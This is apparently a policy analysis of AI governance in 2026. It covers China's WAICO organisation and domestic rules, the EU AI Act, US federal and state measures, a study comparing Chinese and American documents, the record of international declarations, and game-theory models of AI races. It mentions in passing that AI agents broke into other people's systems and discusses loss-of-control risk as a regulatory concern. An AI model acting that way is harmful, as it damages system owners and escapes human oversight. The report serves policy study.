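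Representatives of five more countries, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, signed on 31 July in front of an assistant foreign minister, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported 38 signatories by November.

The fullest membership list is in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from an office that represents European standards bodies in China. It has 37 names:

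| Region | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (SESEC includes Russia here) | 16 | China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Vietnam, Iran |
| Africa | 13 | South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Algeria, Senegal |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |
| Europe | 3 | Belarus, Serbia, Georgia |

No member of the G7 or the European Union had joined, and India, Saudi Arabia and Singapore are not on the list either. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, but they have about 40 per cent of the world's people, more than two-fifths of whom live in China.

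The agreement sets up a Council, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can create working groups and admit outside countries as observers. Any state may join. The seat is in Shanghai, and the Chinese government is the depositary, meaning that it keeps the original treaty and receives the members' formal acceptances. SESEC lists three priorities:

1. Training, joint research and technology for developing countries.
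2. A "supply-demand matching platform" that brings together countries wanting AI and those able to provide it.
3. Support for the UN's work on AI and development.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, which coordinates communications policy among former Soviet states, adds harmonising technical standards and making systems work together. The agreement includes the aim of keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but preventing AI accidents is not one of the three priorities.

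WAICO also differs from the institution that China described in 2023. That institution was to come out of discussions within the UN, whereas WAICO is an independent body outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) notes. Beijing says the organisation will follow the UN Charter and help the UN. Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, seems content with this. He attended the signing and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology, a remark that could apply to China as well as to the United States.

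The organisation is not yet fully operational. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). EconoTimes reported that China was the first of the 38 to approve it and that preparations for full operation were continuing. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November. But Russia's decree accepting the treaty came into force on the same day, so the date may apply only to Russia.

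#### The July 2026 conference

The treaty was the main result of the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports that representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended, and that the conference produced two documents, one on cooperation and development and the other on AI ethics. China's economic planning commission and other departments issued a separate cooperation plan on 17 July. Its eight areas include data, computing power and open-source development, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

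In his speech Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, and named the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations as partners. Two years earlier China had offered ten programmes. Xi also asked for greater awareness of risks and said that AI should stay under human control.

### The rules at home

China regulated its own AI companies before it proposed rules for other countries. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has issued most of the binding domestic rules, one kind of product at a time.

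| In force from | What the rule covers | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see | Register algorithms that can sway public opinion; let users switch off personalised results |
| January 2023 | "Deep synthesis", such as faked faces and voices | Mark content that could mislead the public |
| August 2023 | Generative AI offered to the public in China | Use lawful training data, respect "core socialist values", and pass a security assessment if the service can sway public opinion |
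| September 2025 | AI-generated text, pictures, sound and video | Add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data; platforms must check for them |

In practice, the 2023 rule works as a licensing system. A company that wants to open a chatbot to the Chinese public tests it and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, which reviews them before passing the application to Beijing. Under the technical requirements of February 2024, the company must ask its model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The 5 per cent limit prevents a chatbot from passing simply by refusing everything.

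Those requirements list 31 risks, starting with threats to the political system and including discrimination, commercial secrets and privacy. They are serious controls before release that companies cannot ignore, but most of them concern a model's output to the public. The 2023 rule exempts AI that a company develops without offering it to people in China, so it would not cover a dangerous model that never left the laboratory or an agent used only inside the company.

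The AI Safety Governance Framework addresses the dangers that worry Western safety researchers. A national standards committee published it in September 2024, under the regulator's guidance and expressly to carry out Xi's 2023 initiative. The first version included, in a long list of risks, the remote possibility that AI might one day seek power and escape human control. The September 2025 revision covered this risk at much greater length. It made preventing loss of control a guiding principle and recommended that people keep the final decision and be able to halt a system quickly in an emergency. It also covered the risks that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that flaws in open-source models could spread to everything built on them.

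The framework is voluntary, and companies that disregard it face no penalties. Chinese regulators often test an idea in voluntary documents before making it compulsory, so the framework may be a first step towards binding rules. At the July 2026 conference, the Chinese side promised to speed up important standards and run a pilot programme of ethics reviews, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026).

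### Risk policy or a bid for influence

China's domestic rules are the best evidence that Beijing is sincere about its proposals. The required tests and registration use up Chinese companies' time and money, even though the government wants them to win the AI race. If Beijing cared only about appearances, it could have written the international texts without regulating its own industry. The 2025 revision of the framework is also hard to explain as diplomacy, because it mostly gives Chinese developers and users technical advice. Some people outside the government are pushing for AI safety too. *World AI Conference Recap*, by the Beijing safety group Concordia AI, describes the 2025 conference as a hub for workshops and policy discussions on AI safety.

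China's strict AI rules protect the Communist Party's control of information, which it would want to protect even if advanced AI posed no danger to anyone else. China has so far issued only guidance on the risk of losing control of AI. By American accounts, Chinese diplomats in Geneva treated that risk as an academic question in May 2024, four months before the first framework came out. The 2025 revision suggests that official opinion may well have changed since.

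Plenty of evidence suggests that influence is one of Beijing's motives. The Foreign Ministry itself spoke of "first mover advantage". WAICO has its seat in China, and its matching platform would presumably bring customers to Chinese suppliers. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) connects this diplomacy with Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model that anyone can download. In August 2026 Kimi K3 ranked third on one index of AI performance, behind two American models, and it was much cheaper to run. Chatham House thinks Beijing is courting developing countries to win their support in setting the rules for AI.

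This could matter most for technical standards. If a ministry in Zambia builds its systems on Chinese models, trains its staff on Chinese courses and adopts standards agreed in Shanghai, changing supplier will be expensive, even though nobody forced it into these choices. *Waico*, an opinion article in The Business Times, argues that the organisation can shape the use of AI around the world without formal authority. SESEC compares the organisation to the Belt and Road and leaves open whether it will bring "genuine pluralism or de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards".

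WAICO's members have their own aims, however. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa can take the training and still buy from American companies. Most members lack the money and chips to build advanced models, so an organisation that offers some of both is attractive whatever China's motives. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are also among the five countries named in the American chip rule of November 2026. Nothing suggests that the rule was connected to WAICO, but it gives those governments a reason to want a second supplier.

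A government can worry about AI accidents and also want the body that deals with them to sit in its largest city. The two motives would lead to different behaviour only if safety required China to give up something valuable, for example if other WAICO members asked for a limit on open-source models that Chinese companies wanted to export. The Council has not yet faced such a choice in public.

China has invited rivals to join Waico, including the European Commission, which informed national experts, Zerkalo.az reported. Just before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. If they joined, they would be strong enough to challenge China in the Council, which a country interested only in influence should not want. But Beijing could be fairly sure that Washington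 would refuse. Trump told the summit that he opposed "globalist regulation", and his government has its own group to protect AI and chip supply chains from China, Pax Silica, which the European Union has already joined.

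## How the Chinese and Western approaches compare

China's central government writes both the country's domestic AI rules and its proposals for the rest of the world. No single government or bloc sets AI policy for the whole West. The European Union has a law with large fines, while Britain concentrates on testing. The American federal government relies mostly on promises from companies, but several American states have passed laws. On some points Europe is closer to China than to the United States.

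### The European Union

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and is taking effect in stages. Bans on certain uses took effect first, in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. With a few exceptions, companies may not offer AI that manipulates people, scores them for their social behaviour, or reads their emotions at work or at school. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts the largest fine for breaking these bans at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

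Rules for general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and AI agents, followed in August 2025. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and loss of control over the AI.

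The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, obtain a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The office is small for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026).

The Commission still started quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. Beijing would presumably like the same information about incidents affecting Chinese networks.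 But OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so Beijing has no comparable power over them and must rely on Washington to pass on a warning.

European enforcement depends heavily on what companies report about themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other campaign groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, for example on how much computing power a company has used. Providers of general-purpose models do not need official approval before releasing them.

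The EU has also postponed a large part of the law. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, delays the rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit checks and policing until December 2027, and the rules for AI inside products such as toys and medical devices until August 2028. The official reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up national authorities.

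### The United States: federal promises and state laws

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that put the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, in charge of classified tests for advanced models. The order also lets companies submit models for government review before release. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls this the administration's first direct engagement with this kind of testing. That slightly overstates how new the order is, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

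Trump's order expressly creates no power to require a licence or permit for developing or distributing a model, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department issued its licence order on Anthropic's models. The department used export-control law, so its action did not contradict the wording of Trump's order. But it showed companies that the voluntary review was only one of the government's tools.

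The federal government's other main instrument is the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump signed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and will have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

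That is an everyday description of loss of control. In early 2025, as Siddiqui and colleagues observed, Trump's officials avoided the word "safety" altogether. In December 2026 the White House announced auditors to "monitor model safety", presumably because AI agents had broken into other people's systems that summer. However, the accord is voluntary, and the companies will choose and pay the auditors.

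Some American states have gone further than Washington. New York's RAISE Act, which sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents from January 2027, covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish a safety framework, and the penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company at the revenue threshold would risk 0.2 per cent of its revenue in New York, compared with at least 3 per cent in the EU. California already requires developers to publish frameworks and protects whistleblowers. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

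These laws may not last. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would create a federal framework and temporarily suspend certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The Justice Department has also joined the AI company xAI's lawsuit challenging a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

### Britain

Britain's main contribution is its testing body, the AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025. It has more staff than the EU's evaluation unit but none of the EU's legal powers. Its influence comes from others using its methods, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has run its software. On 9 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other governments and said he would put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).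 China belongs to the G20 but not the G7, so Britain's G20 agenda could matter to Beijing.

### China compared with Europe and the United States

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred forum | The UN, with WAICO beside it | The G7, G20 and UN, in pursuit of a global pact | Partners it chooses; no global governance |
| Binding force | Binding rules for public services; voluntary guidance on loss of control | Binding, with fines | Mostly voluntary at federal level; binding in some states |
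| Checks before release | The company tests, then the regulator reviews the results | The company assesses its own model; the AI Office can demand access | The government tests if the company agrees |
| Content control | Political and moral limits on what a model may produce | Labels for AI-made content; bans on a few kinds of harmful system | The administration opposes limits it considers ideological |
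| Rights | Rules against discrimination; users can switch off personalised feeds | Bans on social scoring and similar uses; rights assessments from December 2027 | State laws, one of which the federal government is fighting in court |
| Open models | Promotes them, except for "sensitive" technology | Less paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk | No general licence to distribute a model |
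| Extreme risks | Voluntary framework | Binding duties for the most advanced models | Voluntary accord and classified tests; state laws on safety frameworks |
| Aid to poorer countries | Training places and cooperation through WAICO | None under the AI Act | Loans and volunteers for countries that adopt American AI |

Of China, the EU and the US, China is the strictest before release and the EU is the strictest afterwards. Suppose a company wants to launch the same chatbot in Shanghai, Paris and Chicago. In Shanghai, it has to put at least 1,000 questions to the model and wait while officials look at the answers. In Paris, it can launch once its documents are in order, but the AI Office may ask to see the model later. In Chicago, it can choose to offer the model to the government for tests before launch, and from 2028 it will have an annual audit if it is a large enough developer.

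But the Chinese questions are mainly about content. Wasil and Durgin quote the technical standard behind them, which lists output that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or promotes extremism. The standard also requires providers to suspend service to any user who enters three illegal or "unhealthy" prompts in a row, or five in a day. No Western government in this comparison has such a rule.

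Europeans do control content, though usually to protect particular victims. An EU-wide ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Chinese and EU rules are most alike on labelling AI-generated material, where the EU's took effect eleven months after China's. A company could probably design one labelling system to satisfy both, although China's aim is to curb rumours and the EU's is to prevent deception.

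Both the Chinese and the Western texts condemn discrimination. The EU gives people the strongest grounds to challenge an organisation that uses AI. From December 2027, certain organisations will have to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before using them. In China, the authorities that protect users from companies also decide what users may say. They can effectively enforce a rule against unfair recommendation algorithms, but no independent body would enforce a rule against unfair treatment by the state.

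Disagreement over open models is greater within the West than between China and the West. Regulators cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Chinese developers tend to present openness as a safety measure. Siddiqui and colleagues report that Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI company, argued in the release paper for one of its models that wide access was a better defence against harm than restriction. Many American and European developers would say the same. The EU exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

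Binding rules on the most extreme risks exist only in the EU and a few American states. China's technical standard warns providers to be cautious with any model able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify", but it includes no test for those abilities. Its numerical requirements concern the model's answers.

Washington's offer to poorer countries is the newest part of the comparison. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that developing countries were "falling behind" and presented several programmes, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The Treasury will start a fund at the World Bank. The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, will provide technical helpers. The Commerce Department will include partner countries' AI companies in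 packages of American technology.

China's offer is similar in structure but provides courses instead of volunteers, and both governments appeal to sovereignty. For Beijing, sovereignty means that each government sets its own rules. Kratsios defined it as "owning and using best-in-class technology", which in practice means American technology. Countries receiving both offers could reasonably conclude that each power wants to help them become independent of the other.

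The US, China and the EU also disagree about where to talk. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, European officials renewed their push for a global AI pact, hoping that a weaker Trump and an angrier public would make it easier, according to a Financial Times report in Uuk's newsletter. China has asked for international rules since 2023, so the EU is closer to China than to the US on whether such rules should exist. But the two would soon disagree about what the rules should say. The EU wants powerful models tested, and it would be unlikely to accept a Chinese text that lets each government decide how strict to be.

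### The study of 44 documents

Siddiqui and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of Chinese and American thinking about AI. To find common ground for talks between the two governments, they looked for overlap in what each country tells its own people. They therefore left out international declarations, and they also excluded think-tank reports and court decisions.

The researchers collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Most of the government texts came from two existing collections, by the Digital Policy Alert database and Concordia AI. The company texts were white papers and the technical reports that developers publish with new models. The researchers mostly kept to 2023 and later, but went back to 2021 where Chinese company documents were scarce. They also included two proposals by scholars for a Chinese AI law.

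Researchers fluent in both languages then read each document line by line. They marked passages that dealt with a risk or with a way of governing AI, using a list of categories adapted from a Georgetown University database. This gave 430 quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American. For each category they compared the two sets and graded the overlap:

- **Strong:** most or all of the material shows the two countries understanding the subject in the same way.
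- **Moderate:** there is some common understanding, but also important differences.
- **Weak:** most of the evidence points to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI itself to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and the public together |
| Moderate | Systems that fail in unusual conditions; bias and discrimination; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Building new institutions; watermarks and labels; testing models; attacking models to find flaws; outside audits; licensing and registration |
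| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; legal liability; pilot schemes |

The two countries agree more about the risks of AI than about how to govern it. Seven of the eight risks received at least a moderate grade for agreement, compared with eight of the thirteen ways of governing AI. The strong grades went to the easiest subjects, such as favouring reliable products and consulting experts, which don't require any government to give anything up. Privacy, the only risk with a weak grade, is also a subject on which the two political systems differ a good deal.

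The moderate grades are the most informative because the reasons for them are specific. On dangerous capabilities, both sides mention chemical and biological weapons but approach them differently. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models on more than 20 items, including knowledge of hazardous chemicals, which it listed under "content security" alongside gambling and pornography. Under Biden's October 2023 order on AI, the question was how much a model would add to what a would-be attacker could already find on the internet. A Chinese tester working from that list would check whether the model says something forbidden, while an American tester would check whether its answer helps anyone build a weapon. A model that refuses to answer could pass the Chinese test but fail the American one if somebody found a way around the refusal.

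Both countries required companies to report some AI systems, but used different criteria. Biden's order required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological data. China required them to register services that could influence public opinion. The American rule used computing power as a rough guide to a model's ability, while the Chinese rule was based on reach. A small model with a large audience would therefore have had to be reported only under the Chinese rule, and a huge model kept in a laboratory only under the American one.

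American documents treated outside audits as desirable in themselves, whereas a white paper by Alibaba recommended them to companies that could not do the testing alone. Concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control appeared in both Chinese and American texts, but was much more common in the American ones.

Both countries worried about thieves stealing model weights. Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the two governments discuss how to keep AI models from terrorists and criminals, and how to test for abilities that matter to national security. The Chinese and Western approaches overlap moderately on these subjects. The researchers did not simply pick the subjects with the strongest agreement, and they warn that talks are not necessarily most valuable where the two sides agree.

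#### How far to trust the grades

The grades are the judgements of two of the researchers, who graded each subject separately and then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They did not calculate how often their first answers matched, either for the grades or for the earlier step of marking passages, where they relied on flagging doubtful cases and on an editor's spot checks. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a different pair would have called privacy "moderate" or testing "strong". The broad order of the subjects is probably sound, since it is hard to imagine anyone finding more agreement on liability than on reliability.

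The two sets of documents also come from different kinds of sources. Nearly half of the Chinese quotations come from companies, while 161 of the 189 American ones come from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order. As a result, the study sometimes compares a Chinese company's white paper with a president's instructions. The researchers excluded state and city rules, which was reasonable for a study of national policy in 2024 but in 2026 would leave out the only binding American laws written for frontier developers.

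The study's largest problem is its age. Trump revoked Biden's order after the researchers had finished their analysis, and they acknowledge that their American evidence relies heavily on it. The study also predates both versions of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. If it were repeated today, the overlap on bias would probably be smaller, because the US federal government has lost interest in the subject. The overlap on loss of control and cyberattacks would probably be larger, since both governments now discuss them in public and have agreed to create a channel for incidents.

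### Who signs what

Signatures on international texts are a second measure, with a record that runs up to November 2026. They show what governments are willing to say together in public, which can differ from what they tell their own companies.

| Text | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 29 signatories | Signed | Signed |
| UN resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, March 2024 | Adopted without a vote; 123 co-sponsors | Led | Co-sponsored |
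| Seoul AI summit statement, May 2024 | A smaller group of governments | Signed | Did not sign |
| UN resolution on cooperation and capacity-building, July 2024 | Adopted by the General Assembly | Co-sponsored | Led |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 61 countries | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in England, two weeks before Biden and Xi met at Woodside. The declaration, as quoted by Wasil and Durgin, describes "substantial risks" from deliberate misuse of AI or loss of control over it, and calls many of the dangers "inherently international in nature". It was the broadest early statement on the subject that both governments signed, but it committed them to very little.

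In 2024 the United States and China each supported a non-binding UN resolution on AI that promoted the other's preferred theme. The United States sponsored the first, and China joined 122 other countries in co-sponsoring it, according to Fortune (2024). It passed by consensus, with the backing of all 193 members, as PBS's *The UN adopts a resolution* (2024) explains. The text links AI to human rights, a term Beijing does not usually bring up itself. China's own resolution that July called on rich countries to close the gap with poorer ones, and the United States supported it. The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* cites the American resolution by name in its opening paragraphs.

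The first break came in May 2024, when China did not sign the statement at the Seoul summit. Siddiqui and colleagues take this as a sign that the Bletchley consensus had limits. The Chinese company Zhipu nevertheless signed the safety pledges that companies made there, which it probably would not have done if its government had objected strongly. (The military summit in Seoul that September, whose text China also declined to endorse, was a separate event.)

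The United States and China reversed positions at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, when China signed the joint statement and the United States refused. The 61 signatories also included India, France and Germany, while Britain refused as well, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech against rules that would hold the technology back, and said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The statement was mild, calling for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and safe, and mentioning energy use, according to BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation*. Canada signed it, so America's closest allies were divided.

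In New Delhi a year later, Kratsios called for "firmly rejecting" attempts at global governance of AI, arguing that "bureaucracies and centralized control" would hold back its adoption. He does not name any organisation in the White House's account of the speech, but he was most likely referring to the UN, which had a new scientific panel and dialogue on AI, both of which China had wanted.

The Paris Call, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, is the most demanding text of the series. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories, along with four civil-society groups and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere.

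The signatories promised a common framework for testing advanced models, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The tests should cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and the results should go into a public collection after sensitive material is removed. Signatories will also strengthen early warning of serious incidents, and developers will build in a way to shut down their models and let independent experts examine them. The French announcement includes no timetable or penalties.

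Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed the declaration, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports, and neither did Google or Meta. The leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, but their countries are not on the list of signatories either. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states might choose different ways of monitoring models. No Chinese company signed, and China may not have been invited, since it is not on the French list of participants. The common framework would also draw on the international network of testing institutes, to which China does not belong.

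Support for international statements on AI has shrunk as they have become more specific. At Bletchley, dozens of governments, including the United States and China, agreed that advanced AI is dangerous. Only six signed a text that has them test it and publish the results. Similarly, at the summits on military AI, both countries endorsed the loosely worded text of 2023, but neither endorsed the 2026 one. Domestic politics also matters. Trump's government refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement, although it was vaguer than what the Biden administration had already signed.

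Whether a government signs an AI declaration is a poor guide to what it does. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions loss of control, but by American accounts showed little interest in that subject in Geneva. The United States has refused to join most of the recent texts, but its government is now arranging audits and classified tests. Bessent took part in Macron's meeting without signing, and the next day, in his New York speech on the dialogue with China, he set out aims much like the promises the Paris signatories had just made to one another.

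## The argument for cooperating on AI, and the arguments against

Bessent and the Paris signatories may want much the same things, but it is less clear that two rivals can get them by talking to each other. The case for trying has four steps:

1. Some of the harm that AI can do crosses borders. An American agent can get into a Chinese hospital's network, and a Chinese model could help someone make a pathogen that spreads to America.
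2. Neither country can prevent this harm alone, because neither controls the other's companies.
3. Fear of falling behind makes each country test its own systems less carefully.
4. Talking can change what each country expects the other to do, and therefore how careful it is willing to be.

Few people dispute that AI accidents can cross borders. Bucknall and colleagues write that rivals commonly cooperate on technology to manage risks that no country can manage alone, citing, for example, a US–China agreement to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency. They also mention sharing costs, as on the International Space Station, but this is a weak reason to cooperate on AI because both countries can pay for their own AI development.

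The claims about racing and talking are more doubtful. Both depend on how much a country would gain by rushing while its rival held back.

### When a promise is enough

Suppose each government can either be careful, holding back powerful models until they pass serious tests, or rush. Each pair of choices gives each government a score, with higher scores for better results. The scores are invented, but their order matters.

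| | China is careful | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **The US is careful** | 4 each | US 0, China 3 |
| **The US rushes** | US 3, China 0 | 2 each |

Both governments do best when both develop AI carefully. The worst result for either is to be careful alone, because it loses the race and is still exposed to whatever its rival releases.

Washington's best choice therefore depends on p, the probability that Beijing will be careful. Being careful earns 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, an average of 4p. Rushing earns 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, an average of 2 + p. Being careful is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must be greater than two thirds.

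If Washington thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Beijing will be careful, being careful has an average payoff of 2.4 and rushing has one of 2.6. Washington therefore rushes, although it would prefer that both were careful. If a year of meetings raises the probability to 75 per cent, the payoffs become 3 for being careful and 2.75 for rushing, so Washington chooses to be careful, even though the technology and the two governments' aims have not changed. Beijing is making the same calculation about Washington, so doubt on one side can be enough to make both rush.

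A promise by itself may not raise the probability much. A government that secretly plans to rush scores 3 if its rival is careful and only 2 if its rival also rushes, so it too would promise to be careful, to encourage its rival to do the same. Since honest and dishonest governments would make the same promise, it is weak evidence. Actions that a rushing government would rather avoid, such as showing the other side's engineers how it tests its models or reporting an embarrassing accident, are better evidence. This is a reason to value technical exchanges above summit statements.

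If the score for rushing alone rises from 3 to 5, because the winner of the race might gain a lasting military or economic lead, rushing earns 2 + 3p on average. Being careful still earns 4p, which is less for any probability p. Washington would therefore rush even if it were certain that Beijing would be careful. Beijing would do the same, and each would end up with 2 when both could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister described at the 2026 summit on military AI. Talks that only changed each side's beliefs about the other would not stop either from rushing.

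Checks and penalties could make being careful the better choice again. Suppose a government that rushes alone has an even chance of being caught and loses 3 points if it is, perhaps through sanctions. Rushing alone is then worth 3.5 points on average, and being careful is better if the chance that the other government will be careful is above 80 per cent. The same penalty would also work if checks caught only four in ten cheats, but each government would then have to be more than 90 per cent sure that the other would be careful.

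If the two governments face the same choice every year, each can punish the other's cheating by rushing in later years. A government that cheats gains one point that year and loses two in every later year in which its rival rushes in response. This works only if each side can see what the other did and there are later years in which to respond. There may be none if one side wins the race outright.

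Much of the disagreement about AI talks is about whether the score for rushing alone is closer to 3 or to 5. People who expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, will choose a score near 3, while those who expect the first country with a far more capable system to dominate the rest will choose 5 or more. The score also varies by subject, and it is low for a promise such as the Lima statement, which neither country would gain by breaking.

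### More racers, and what they know

Most of the companies that build frontier models compete with others in their own country as well as abroad. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race with any number of teams. Their model works as follows:

- Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
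- A team's score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
- That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

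If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, where e is the level of enmity. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster four times in five.

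Armstrong and colleagues worked out similar formulas for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everybody's. With μ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Racers | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, full enmity (e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two, half enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
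| Five, half enmity | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this table more racers always means more danger, and less enmity means less. (There is an exception outside the table. If teams know only their own skill and skill counts for much more than corner-cutting, extra racers make the race slightly safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.)

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when the teams know how far ahead the leader is. Suppose they can all see that the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is total (e = 1). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the team behind could overtake it by dropping its own safety just below 0.2. That team would then probably cause a disaster, but it would take the chance because it regards the leader's success as equally bad. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety to 0.3. In general, its safety level can be no higher than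 its lead divided by e. Teams that don't know who is ahead don't have to cut safety to protect a narrow lead.

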